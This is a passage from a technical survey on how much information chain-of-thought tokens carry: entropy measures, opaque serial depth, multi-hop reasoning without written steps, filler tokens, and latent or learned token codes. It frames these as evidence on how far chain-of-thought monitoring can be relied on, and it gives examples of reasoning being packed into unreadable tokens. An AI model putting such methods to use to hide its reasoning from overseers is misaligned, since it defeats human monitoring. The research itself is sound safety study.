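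High entropy can also come from uncertainty about connectives or formatting rather than about the argument. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into uncertainty about three choices: whether to write a connective or formatting token, which one to write, and which other token to write if not. In an example they constructed, one position has high uncertainty about whether to write a connective but almost none about what comes after it. At a second position, the uncertainty is between different results. The first has higher entropy than the second, even though its uncertainty about content is only a sixteenth as large. In models trained on mathematics or on another model's reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26 to 41% of the most uncertain fifth of tokens.

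Some connectives do affect what follows. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane measured 0.81 nats, or about 1.2 bits, of mutual information between the connective and the next content token. Sampling "So" rather than "Wait" can therefore change the direction of the reasoning. The measurement doesn't show whether either word carries a result that the model had already computed.

### Where the results are

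If entropy marks the tokens that matter, a model should be able to answer from those tokens alone. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio et al., 2026) tested this on six models by deleting part of each finished chain and asking the model to answer from the rest. With moderate to heavy cuts to gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025, keeping random sentences preserved 78 to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89% for the highest-entropy sentences and 40 to 79% for the lowest-entropy ones. Across the models and tasks, neither entropy rule reliably beat random selection.

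Keeping single low-entropy tokens beat chance on mathematics but not on other tasks. Candussio and colleagues attribute this to numbers having low entropy. Once the context calls for a digit, there are only ten options, and a preceding calculation often determines which one comes next. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise lists simple calculations among the low-entropy parts of a model's output. This is direct evidence against treating a token's entropy as a measure of its content, since the tokens that state results are among the least uncertain.

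In the cleanest version of the experiment, the researchers kept only the number tokens and restored the internal vectors those tokens had in the full chain. The models then came close to their original accuracy on AIME 2025 with 10 to 20% of the tokens. Keeping low-entropy tokens other than numbers produced no comparable recovery. However, the restored vectors had been computed with the whole chain present, so they could hold far more information than the numbers themselves. Without those vectors, accuracy was lower with only the numbers than with low-entropy tokens of all kinds.

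Tests like these can also make a selection rule look better than it is. Papamichalis and Ruane found that between a quarter and a half of the accuracy from shortened chains came from places where the chain had already stated the answer. After they removed those places, no method of scoring tokens beat keeping a random unbroken block of text.

Mathematical text usually has low entropy, but there are exceptions. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds many formula fragments, such as the codes for fractions and square roots, among the high-entropy tokens. In one of its examples, a model wrote "x-2=e", and the high entropy of the mistaken "e" signaled a likely error.

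Averages over whole chains need the same care. Zhao and colleagues scored 10,000 chains from QwQ-32B and found an average entropy of 1.27 bits per token outside their merged phrases and slightly less inside them, against a ceiling of 17.2 bits. They describe the merged tokens as using only 6% of the vocabulary's information capacity. But the entropies in a chain add up to the entropy of the whole chain given the question, which measures how much the text would differ if the model tried the same question again. At about 11,500 tokens per chain, the total is roughly 14,000 bits. If the question has one correct answer, none of those bits are needed to specify it. If a chain consisted only of results the model was certain of, it would score zero on this measure, even though each token could still carry close to 17 bits about its result across different problems.

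Two other measures are closer to what is needed. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs Through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2025) estimates the information gain of each reasoning step and uses it to find where a model's reasoning fails. This connects the text to the answer, but it doesn't divide a step's gain among its tokens. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) looks for positions where a model's internal vector has high mutual information with the correct answer, and finds that these mostly correspond to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The vector at "Wait" may contain a lot of information about the answer, but only the word reaches the first layer of the next pass.

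### Density and correctness

In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) asked whether correct chains spread their information more evenly than wrong ones. They tested six small models on 60 school maths problems from GSM8K. Four were ordinary Qwen2.5 models, and two were Qwen models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

Their main metric is the variance in surprise across the steps of a reasoning chain. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. They average this over the tokens in each step, then rescale the averages within each chain so that the least surprising step scores 0 and the most surprising scores 1, and take the variance of these scores. A low variance means that the information is evenly spread across the steps. Their other metric, the Caveman ratio, is the share of words that a simple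 program can remove as predictable grammar, such as "the" and "is".

| Model | Accuracy | Variance in correct chains minus variance in wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.7% | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.7% | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0% | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | −0.001 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.7% | +0.013 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 76.7% | +0.014 |

Kalhan and colleagues conclude that even density goes with correct answers in ordinary models, that the link fades as models get larger, and that it reverses in the R1 models. The table doesn't support this. They read +0.020 as lower variance in correct chains and +0.013 as higher variance, but by their own definition a positive number always means higher variance. Elsewhere they give the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B as +0.002, at the same accuracy. The samples are also small, since the larger R1 model got only 14 problems wrong.

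They also tried to change the density directly. Asking Qwen2.5-3B for compact, symbolic notation reduced its accuracy from 60% to 50%, a difference of six problems. Inserting a corrective phrase whenever the density drifted reduced accuracy to 8.3%. They take this as evidence that the model's reasoning depends on its natural density, but interrupting a model mid-step might reduce its accuracy at any density. Inserting a neutral phrase at the same points would test this.

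A gentler method adjusted the key-value cache after each token according to its entropy, and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%, again a gain of six problems. Under this method, correct chains had lower average entropy than wrong ones (p = 0.019). High entropy may mark uncertainty, with models more often right when they are confident. That explanation fits the result at least as well as Kalhan and colleagues' view that high entropy is a sign of dense computation.

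Neither metric measures how much information a chain carries about its intermediate results. The rescaling removes the overall level of surprise, so a chain with ten times as much information per token could get the same score. The Caveman ratio would rate "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 43" as equally dense. The models used greedy decoding, so there was no sampling noise to subtract. The surprise measured how uncertain the model's prediction was at each token, and a sum predicted with high confidence scored close to zero.

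## Counting the serial steps behind one token

The model must compute everything a token records before the token is sampled, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. The key-value cache lets a pass reuse work from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers computed there. So even if a token has room for several results, it can record them all only if the model can compute them by the last layer.

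### A rule applied twice

Suppose a prompt contains a table that maps each number from 00 to 99 to another number in that range, chosen at random. The table includes 17 → 58, 58 → 03 and 03 → 91, and the task is to start at 17 and apply the table repeatedly. Each state takes log2 100, or 6.6 bits, so a 16.6-bit token can hold two states.

Starting from 17, a model that does one lookup per pass writes 58, then 03, then 91. To write 58 and 03 as one token, it has to look up 17 and then 58 in the same pass. It could then write 03 alone, since the next lookup needs only 03, and the text would be just as short. The saving comes from doing two steps in one pass, which is internalising. Recording 58 would help only if a later step needed it, for example if the question asked for the total of all the numbers visited, and the pass would still have to do both lookups.

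Now suppose there are two starting numbers, 17 and 62, and the table sends 62 to 40. Neither lookup needs the other's result, so the same layers can do both at once. One token can stand for both results, 58 and 40, at 13.3 bits, and the next pass needs both. With this packing, ten rounds take ten tokens instead of twenty, and each pass still does only one lookup's worth of serial work, plus whatever it takes to choose the joint token. Dynamic programming, which builds an answer from many partial results, has many such pairs. A third starting number wouldn't fit, because three states take 19.9 bits.

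A question can need fewer serial steps than its wording suggests. If the rule were "multiply by 7, add 3 and keep the last two digits", two applications would reduce to "multiply by 49, add 24 and keep the last two digits". A random table has no such formula, but a model could look up all 100 entries at once to build a table for two applications, then apply that table to itself to get four, and again to get eight. With a final lookup of the starting number, this takes four rounds instead of eight. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. A transformer can track a state through a sequence of updates, or decide whether two points in a network are connected, if its number of layers grows with just the logarithm of the input length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

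### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put a number on how much can happen between one written token and the next. They call it opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate result. The length is the circuit depth introduced earlier. Each operation in the circuit either combines two numbers, by addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum, or applies a smooth or piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of a function $f$ is then

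$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

where $C$ is any circuit that computes $f$ and $P$ is a path from its input to its output. The circuit's size may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of model weights. Without that limit, a gigantic lookup table could replace any computation with a shallow one. Opaque serial depth is the largest such depth between one set of interpretable results and the next. For an ordinary language model, that is one forward pass at the longest text the model can handle.

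Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. The main trick is to add numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, so that a sum of a thousand numbers takes ten levels. In Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google's Gemma 3 family, each token's vector has 1,152 numbers. One weighted sum of them takes 12 levels, one for the multiplications and eleven for the additions. A whole layer comes to 169 levels if it attends to the latest 512 tokens only, and 181 if it attends to a full-length text. The model has 22 layers of the first type and 4 of the second, and reading the input token and scoring the vocabulary take another 48 levels:

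$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 48 = 4{,}490$$

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The depth comes mostly from the number of layers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 levels to the largest model, because each sum over the tokens then takes one more level.

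Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes these bounds from a model's code. Its results are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that this design probably reduces depth. But the mixture-of-experts model has 28 layers and a text length of 512 tokens, while the Gemma model has 48 layers and a text length of 128,000. At Gemma's average depth per layer, the 20 missing layers account for about two thirds of the gap.

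Other architectures differ by much more than that. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the length of each vector.

| Architecture | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes tokens | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden vector from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its own output vector back for C steps | C × L (log T + log D) |
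| Model with a lasting memory made of vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |
| Text diffusion, which redrafts a whole text repeatedly | One run of the network, if the drafts are interpretable |

A model the size of Gemma 3 27B that reasoned in vectors for a thousand steps would have a depth of nearly 12 million.

### Redwood's version

The figures depend on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede takes judgment. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, proposes a stricter rule and calls the resulting measure NLS depth. Under this rule, an output interrupts the hidden computation only if three conditions hold. The model must have learned to produce that kind of output from pretraining on human-readable material. It can't have new symbols whose meaning comes from elsewhere. And the developer can't have altered it to treat its tokens as a different kind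 of data, such as a code for its internal vectors.

The two definitions differ on blended tokens, such as the weighted averages that Gozeten and colleagues feed back into their models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these as interpretable because they consist of ordinary tokens. Redwood wouldn't, because the model wasn't pretrained on such blends. A chain of a thousand blended tokens therefore has the depth of one forward pass under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, but a thousand under Redwood's.

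Redwood also allows a circuit to use any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation, with at most 10^26 operations in total. For a standard transformer, this gives roughly

$$\text{layers} \times (4\lceil \log_2 D \rceil + \lceil \log_2 T \rceil + 17)$$

For Gemma 3 27B, whose vectors have 5,376 numbers, this comes to 62 × (52 + 17 + 17), or about 5,300. That is less than half the other bound for the same network, so depths for two models are comparable only if we use the same counting rules for both. By Redwood's count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

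NLS depth can't detect packing or internalising. This is deliberate, because Redwood wants a figure that a company can calculate from a model's design before training starts. Training a model to fold several steps into one pass doesn't change the figure, and neither does a length penalty that makes the text unreadable. For example, a model could learn to write "harbour" for the pair 42 and 126 and keep the same NLS depth. The measure only limits the computation possible before a token, so tests are needed to find out what the model actually computes.

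### Why models use much less than the bound

Each of the 11,662 levels of depth is a single addition or multiplication, and one weighted sum takes about 12 of them, so the depth overstates the number of reasoning steps. Looking up an entry in a table needs at least one round of attention, which makes the 62 layers of the largest Gemma model a more realistic starting point. Some of those layers are used for interpreting the question or choosing the wording of the answer.

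A model can also lose serial steps because of the order in which its layers store facts. To answer "When was Obama's wife born?" without writing her name, it has to retrieve the name first and then use it to retrieve the year. If her birth year is stored in layers 10 to 20 and the marriage in layers 25 to 30, a single pass goes through the birth year layers before it has the name. If the model writes "Michelle" first, the next pass has the name from layer 1. The second step may fail even when the layers are in the right order. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of models' internal vectors in which the model correctly retrieved the intermediate person, but higher layers often didn't use that result.

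### Two and three hops without written reasoning

Researchers count these steps in hops, one for each fact a model has to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on invented facts, so that they couldn't have seen the combined answer before. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could succeed when one of the facts was real.

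In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with written reasoning turned off. One set of questions combined facts from Wikidata, such as the two-hop question "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" For questions to be answered from memory, they kept only those where the model knew every individual fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models still correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-hop questions, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

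The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts, which used invented names and were mixed with sixteen decoy chains. They answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones correctly. Kimi, the best of them, was right 99% of the time at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. One likely reason is that attention can reach the prompt from any layer, so the second fact is still available after the model has found the first, whereas a fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it.

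On another task, models often failed even with the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked three models for a point exactly one, two or three connections from a starting point. The models named a direct neighbour 99 to 100% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time, and three connections away 12 to 24%. With an average of three connections per point, a blind guess would be right about 15% of the time at distance two and about a quarter of the time at distance three, so the models probably did no better than guessing at distance three. Finding a point two connections away takes much more than two lookups, because each point has several neighbours and the model also has to rule out any shorter route.

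Smaller models may not manage even the simplest version. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Changing the wording, the answer format or the architecture didn't help. Models of this size have dozens of layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain why they fail at two lookups.

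### GPT-6 Astra

The newest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do many more steps. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 questions and asked each at least 20 times, telling the model to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. In one series, the model had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport was named after the inventor, and each version of the question described that city less directly than the one before.

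| How the question identified the city | Approximate hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two to three for Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. A model might skip some hops, since few capitals have an airport named after an inventor. But if Astra had guessed from that clue, a less direct description of the city shouldn't have reduced its accuracy so much. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 samples per question in this series.

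*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* supports this with a larger test, covering 37 benchmarks with written reasoning turned off. One benchmark requires following a chain of up to ten lookups. Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. In the random-table example, a model with this ability might write only every tenth state, which would make the text a tenth as long while each token still held one number.

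The same tests also estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* put this at 3.5 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on maths. For Astra, the estimate is between eight minutes and an hour if we assume it would score zero on ten hypothetical longer benchmarks, and the best fit without that assumption is 2.5 hours. Time horizon is a poor measure of serial steps, though, because a model can work in parallel on steps that a person does one after another. Subramani points out that the questions Astra got wrong would take someone who knew the facts less than two minutes.

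Astra reportedly uses a looped design, in which each forward pass runs the same layers more than once. A fact stored in an early layer would then be available again on the second run, after the later layers have already run once. Subramani thinks this may explain the jump, though Astra and Sol may also differ in size and training, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate these effects. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* argues that ordinary extra layers would do everything looping does. Both looping and extra layers add hidden computation before the next token, so either may reduce the need for written steps.

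Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network calling the change "potentially reckless". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied, in a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If Pachocki is right, the limit on serial steps per token has not risen dramatically, which is reassuring. But it would also mean that Astra can answer questions with about twice as many hops as Sol without a dramatic increase in depth, so earlier models probably left much of their depth unused. Monitoring that relies on a model having to write down its third or fourth step therefore needs more evidence than the number of layers.

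### Filler tokens

Some models do better when the text contains filler tokens unrelated to the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 500. Filler tokens add passes through the model but don't allow a longer chain of serial steps, because they feed no new result into the first layer. At layer 30, the last filler position can read what earlier positions had computed by layer 29, but the final position of the question could have done the same. Any route from the question to the answer goes up through the layers once, whichever positions it visits. In the random-table example, the number of layers still limits the rounds of lookups even with a hundred dots, whereas writing 03 feeds that result into the first layer of the next pass, which can continue from there.

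Filler tokens add room to work in parallel. Suppose a model must decide whether any three numbers in a list of ten add up to zero. There are 120 sets of three, and the vector at one position may have room to check only a few. With 120 filler tokens, each position could check one set, and the answer's position could collect the results in a later layer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests the effect of filler tokens by adding a sequence of counting numbers to the end of the user's message. Astra didn't write these tokens, so it couldn't have hidden anything in them. With 500 of them, its accuracy on competition maths rose by 12.4 percentage points from a baseline of 77.1%, and 1,000 raised it no further. Accuracy on a hashing task rose by about four points from 20.4%. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler tokens reduced accuracy by 14 points.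 The chain of lookups would be the best check on whether filler adds serial steps, but Astra already scored 100% on it without filler.

Better performance on maths doesn't show that the model did a longer chain of dependent steps. By the formula for Gemma 3 27B, lengthening a text from 500 tokens to 1,000 adds 20 levels to a depth of more than 11,000, which is too little to matter. More room for parallel computation can still help indirectly with a serial problem. If a step takes five layers at one position but only three when the model spreads it over many positions, that leaves two more layers for the next step. The model can then complete more steps, but the number of layers still limits how many.

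Ordinary words in a chain of thought may help in the same way. A phrase such as "Let me work through this carefully" contains no intermediate result, but each of its tokens gives the model another position at which to compute. Trimming the phrase removes those positions, so accuracy could fall even if the shortened text still contains every result.

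## Merging several results into one token

To pack several results into one token, a model has to invent a code and learn to write and read it. Researchers can instead design the code themselves and train the model to use it. If the model then fails, either the code can't hold enough information or the model can't finish the necessary computation before it has to write the token.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tried this on two tasks where they could list every intermediate result in advance. They used a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and fine-tuned it separately for each task and problem size, usually on 90,000 examples. One task is long multiplication, digit by digit. In the other, the model gets a grid of numbers up to about 100 and has to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the largest total, moving only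 right or down. The standard method fills in a second grid with the best total for reaching each cell:

$$S_{i,j} = \max(S_{i-1,j},\ S_{i,j-1}) + W_{i,j}$$

Here $W_{i,j}$ is the number in the cell and $S_{i,j}$ is the best total on arriving there. Each cell takes one compare-and-add operation. This is the top left corner of one of their 5 × 5 examples:

| Numbers in the grid | Best totals |
|---|---|
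| 15, 5, 59 | 15, 20, 79 |
| 41, 61, 7 | 56, 117, 124 |
| 98, 60, 34 | 154, 214, 248 |

The model was nearly perfect at multiplication with written steps. Without them, it began to struggle when multiplying two three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones, and its accuracy on grids fell as the number of cells grew.

Zhu and colleagues first removed every word from the multiplication text, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models fine-tuned on the shorter text did about as well as before, and sometimes better. This is pure trimming, because every result still has its own tokens.

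### One token per number

They then replaced the written results with latent tokens. Every latent token is the same placeholder, but each comes with a vector of zeros and ones that encodes a number. The vector has ten entries for each decimal digit, and exactly one entry in each group of ten is a 1. For multiplication it has 20 entries, ten for the digit and ten for the carry. For grids it has 50, enough for any number up to 99,999. One new layer turns a latent token's vector into an input for the next pass, and another predicts the next vector from the output of the model's last layer.

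Only one entry per group can be a 1, so the shorter vector has 100 valid settings (6.6 bits) and the longer one has 100,000 (16.6 bits). If the software rounds each prediction to a valid setting, the longer vector can carry exactly as much information as an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The results are therefore relevant to what a single token could do, even though the format is a vector.

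During training, the model received the correct vector for every latent token, so it never had to learn on its own what each token should represent.

In multiplication, one latent token replaces a whole line of working. To work out 8493 × 7, the model starts with 3 × 7 = 21, and the token records the digit 1 and the carry 2. Later computation can use both values, the 1 in the product and the 2 in the next step. This is a modest kind of packing, because both values come from a single multiplication. Accuracy was almost the same as with the full text, and it was higher for multiplying two five-digit numbers. The model still wrote each full product, here 59,451, in ordinary digits.

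On grids, each latent token holds one total. The 25 totals in the 5 × 5 example have 71 digits between them, so if each digit takes a token, the latent version needs about a third as many tokens for the numbers. Accuracy held up less well here, falling by 9% on 4 × 5 grids.

A lack of room in the vector can't explain this loss. A path through a 4 × 5 grid visits eight cells, so no total is above 800 or so, which takes less than 10 bits, and the vector has room for 16.6. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the tokens require too much computation, which is plausible. When the model writes 248 digit by digit, it has three forward passes to get the number right, but with a latent token it has to compute all three digits in one pass. Another possible cause is that the two new layers start from random values and are trained on the data only once.

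### Changing a stored value

A model might write correct intermediate results without using them. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed one number in a written chain, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If later steps use the number, the final answer should follow from the false value. When they changed the first carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model answered 59,471, which is the product that the false carry gives.

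Across 9,999 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, the model's final answer matched the predicted wrong answer 7,383 times, or 74%, which was clearly lower than the success rate on grids. The most common reason for failure, with 1,291 cases, was a shortcut. In one problem that included 7967 × 1000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the product as 7,967,000, apparently copying the number instead of assembling it from the digits. In another 767 cases the model added the partial products wrongly, and in 496 a partial product didn't match its own digits.

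The experiment is good evidence that the model reads most of its written results, as a computer program reads its variables. But Zhu and colleagues ran it on ordinary text, not latent tokens. In the latent version of multiplication, the model might work out 8493 × 7 directly and ignore the four latent tokens in front of the product. Changing the vectors of those tokens would test whether the model uses them.

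### From a 5 × 5 grid to a 3 × 3 grid

Zhu and colleagues then tried a much harsher merge, which reduces the 25 latent tokens for a 5 × 5 grid to nine. They describe it as merging neighbouring tokens, which suggests that each new token stores several totals. If so, a failure could mean that the tokens had run out of room. But three details indicate that each token holds only one total:

- Their diagram of the method marks some cells as dropped, and its caption says that these cells don't appear in the new chain of thought.
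- The vector has places for five digits, while two three-digit totals need six. Nine tokens would have to hold nearly three totals each to preserve all 25.
- When they break down the accuracy by the size of the stored value, they treat each token as having one value.

The model therefore had to compute the missing totals internally. Keeping every other row and column of a 5 × 5 grid would leave nine cells. In the corner shown above, the remaining cells would be 15, 79, 154 and 248. To get 248 from the other three, the model has to work out 20 and 56, then 117, then 124 and 214, and then 248. That takes three compare-and-add operations in sequence, which matches the maximum Zhu and colleagues give for the new tokens. Each token in the original version took one such operation.

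Accuracy fell sharply after the merge. The model still got most one-digit and two-digit totals right, but almost none of the larger ones. The limit was computation rather than bits, since three-digit totals had fitted into the same 50 entries before. The merge mainly changed how much work the model had to do between one token and the next.

Zhu and colleagues say the pattern arises because small numbers are easier to calculate, so the model can handle the extra work. But in a grid, small totals also take fewer steps. If they kept every other row and column, nearly all the two-digit totals would be in the first row or column, where each cell can be reached only one way and there is nothing to compare. We therefore can't tell from the breakdown whether larger numbers or more steps caused the failures.

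They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal vectors, on each layer. With both the mild and the harsh merge, the probes could not predict the next latent token's value in the early layers, but their accuracy rose quickly from about layer 20. If the model only finishes computing a total that late in the pass, few layers remain for a second operation that depends on it.

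Merging the totals on each diagonal into one token would test packing properly, but Zhu and colleagues didn't try it. The totals on a diagonal running from bottom left to top right, such as 154, 117 and 79, depend only on the diagonal before, not on each other. A 5 × 5 grid has nine such diagonals, so this merge would also take nine tokens, with one round of comparing and adding between each token and the next. The longest diagonal has five totals, or 15 digits, which would need a vector of 150 entries and carry about 50 bits. If a model could learn this code but not the 3 × 3 version, the serial steps would be the problem.

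### Deleting the written steps one at a time

The 3 × 3 merge removed most of the results at once. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had already shown that models can internalise far more if the steps disappear gradually. They first trained a model to write out all its steps, then deleted tokens from the start of the chain of thought and continued training. After $t$ training steps, the number of deleted tokens is

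$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where $T$ is the number of training steps in one run through the data and $\Delta$ is the number of tokens to delete per run. For 12 × 34, the full text contains 48 + 360 with the digits of each number reversed. The model loses the 8, then the 4, then the plus sign, and so on, until it has to write the answer straight after the question.

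GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, learned this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy, without writing any of the original 246-token chain of thought. When Deng and colleagues trained a model on questions and answers alone, it got 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. A model that wrote out every step was 100% accurate but eleven times slower.

This method internalises reasoning deliberately, and it needs a complete written solution for every training problem. It also has to remove the reasoning gradually. Deng and colleagues deleted eight tokens per run through the data, and deleting 16 gave worse results, as did deleting from the end of the chain instead of the beginning. They had to reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past updates, after each deletion. In about 2% of cases they also deleted more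 tokens than the schedule required, to make the change to the next stage less abrupt.

Two features of multiplication help explain this strong result. Most of the work can happen in parallel, because none of the 81 products of single digits depends on another. The model also writes the answer in 19 tokens, starting with the units, so it can handle the carries over many forward passes. Some serial work therefore still goes through written tokens, in this case the tokens of the answer.

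School maths problems from GSM8K have answers of about two tokens, and here internalising cost accuracy:

| Model | All steps written | Steps gradually deleted | Never trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

The written steps in this dataset were short, with a median of 19 to 24 tokens. If a model can't internalise every step, training can stop before all of them are removed. GPT-2 Small never managed problems with two eleven-digit numbers without written steps, but with some of the steps deleted it was more than 70% accurate and ran at four times the original speed.

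### Learned codes for sixteen tokens

Researchers can also have a separate network learn the code. *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that compresses 16 tokens of text into one vector and replaces that vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored ones. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the 16 tokens from the stored vector and the question. Training adjusts the network, the decoder and the stored vectors to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Each stored vector's position in the list becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary.

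Each new token carries at most 10 bits, while 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 272 bits. One new token can't distinguish all pairs of two-digit numbers, which would take 13 bits. So if a stretch of text contains two such numbers, the token can preserve both only when the question makes most of the possibilities unlikely. The decoder could also output a number that it inferred from the question rather than read from the token.

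Su and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on maths solutions in which codes replaced the beginning of the text. They varied the length of this part at random, from nothing to 256 tokens, so that the model saw many mixtures of codes and words. The supervision consists of complete written solutions, plus the codes computed from them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training text | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average accuracy on seven maths tests | Average tokens per response |
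|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 11.8% | 9.6% | |
| Full written solution | 80.1% | 33.4% | 579 |
| Steps gradually deleted | 29.6% | 18.3% | 363 |
| Codes for the beginning, then words | 84.1% | 37.9% | 514 |
| Codes for the whole solution | 19.9% | 15.0% | |

The mixed version was more accurate than the full written one and 10% shorter. Across three model sizes, the average saving was 17%. Each code replaces 16 tokens with one, so a saving this small means that the models wrote very few codes. On GSM8K, the responses shrank from 210 tokens to 194. If the rest of the text stayed the same length, one code would account for that difference, and four or five would account for the difference on the average test.

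The last row of the table, where codes replaced the whole solution, is the most informative about packing. Accuracy on GSM8K was much closer to the answer-only model's than to that of the model trained on written solutions. The model should have done far better if the codes had held the intermediate results in a form it could read. Su and colleagues suggest that the model needs some remaining text to connect the new tokens with what it learned in pretraining, which may also be true. In another version, they gave each stretch of 16 tokens a 50% chance of being replaced with codes, wherever it stood in the solution. The 8B model then averaged 36.3%, so it could apparently cope with codes in the middle of its reasoning, although Su and colleagues don't report how many codes it wrote. The 3B model scored 20.5% with this version, compared with 25.2% with plain text.

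Compression was much stronger on artificial tasks. In a maze where the model has to collect keys, the average output fell from 1,312 tokens to 375, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. The share of mazes in which at least one of ten attempts reached the goal rose from 43% to 63%. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, the output fell from 49 tokens to 11 and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 96.2%. But a model that wrote only the answer used eight tokens and scored 76.7%, so the written steps had hardly helped. The compressed version scored nearly 20 points higher than the answer-only model with fewer than three extra tokens. It seems unlikely that those tokens produced the gain by storing the written steps. Training on random mixtures may have taught the model to solve the puzzles better internally.

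On this evidence, the maths models mostly kept their results in words and skipped or internalised some of the opening steps. Su and colleagues present the decoder's ability to turn the codes back into text as a safeguard. The decoded text would show what a code stood for in training, but the language model might use the code differently.

Su and colleagues also report results for Deng and colleagues' deletion method, which did far worse than in the original experiments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.6% on GSM8K, compared with 51% for the slightly smaller Mistral 7B in the original experiments. Su and colleagues used solutions about 200 tokens long instead of about 20, so there was much more text for the model to do without.

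### A reserved vocabulary of abstract tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) reports the largest savings. Its method, Abstract-CoT, adds 64 meaningless tokens to the vocabulary. Before answering, the model writes an abstract trace, a sequence of up to 128 of these tokens. The software blocks all other tokens until the trace ends.

No one decides in advance what the abstract tokens stand for, so the training has to give them a use. It alternates between two exercises, three times over:

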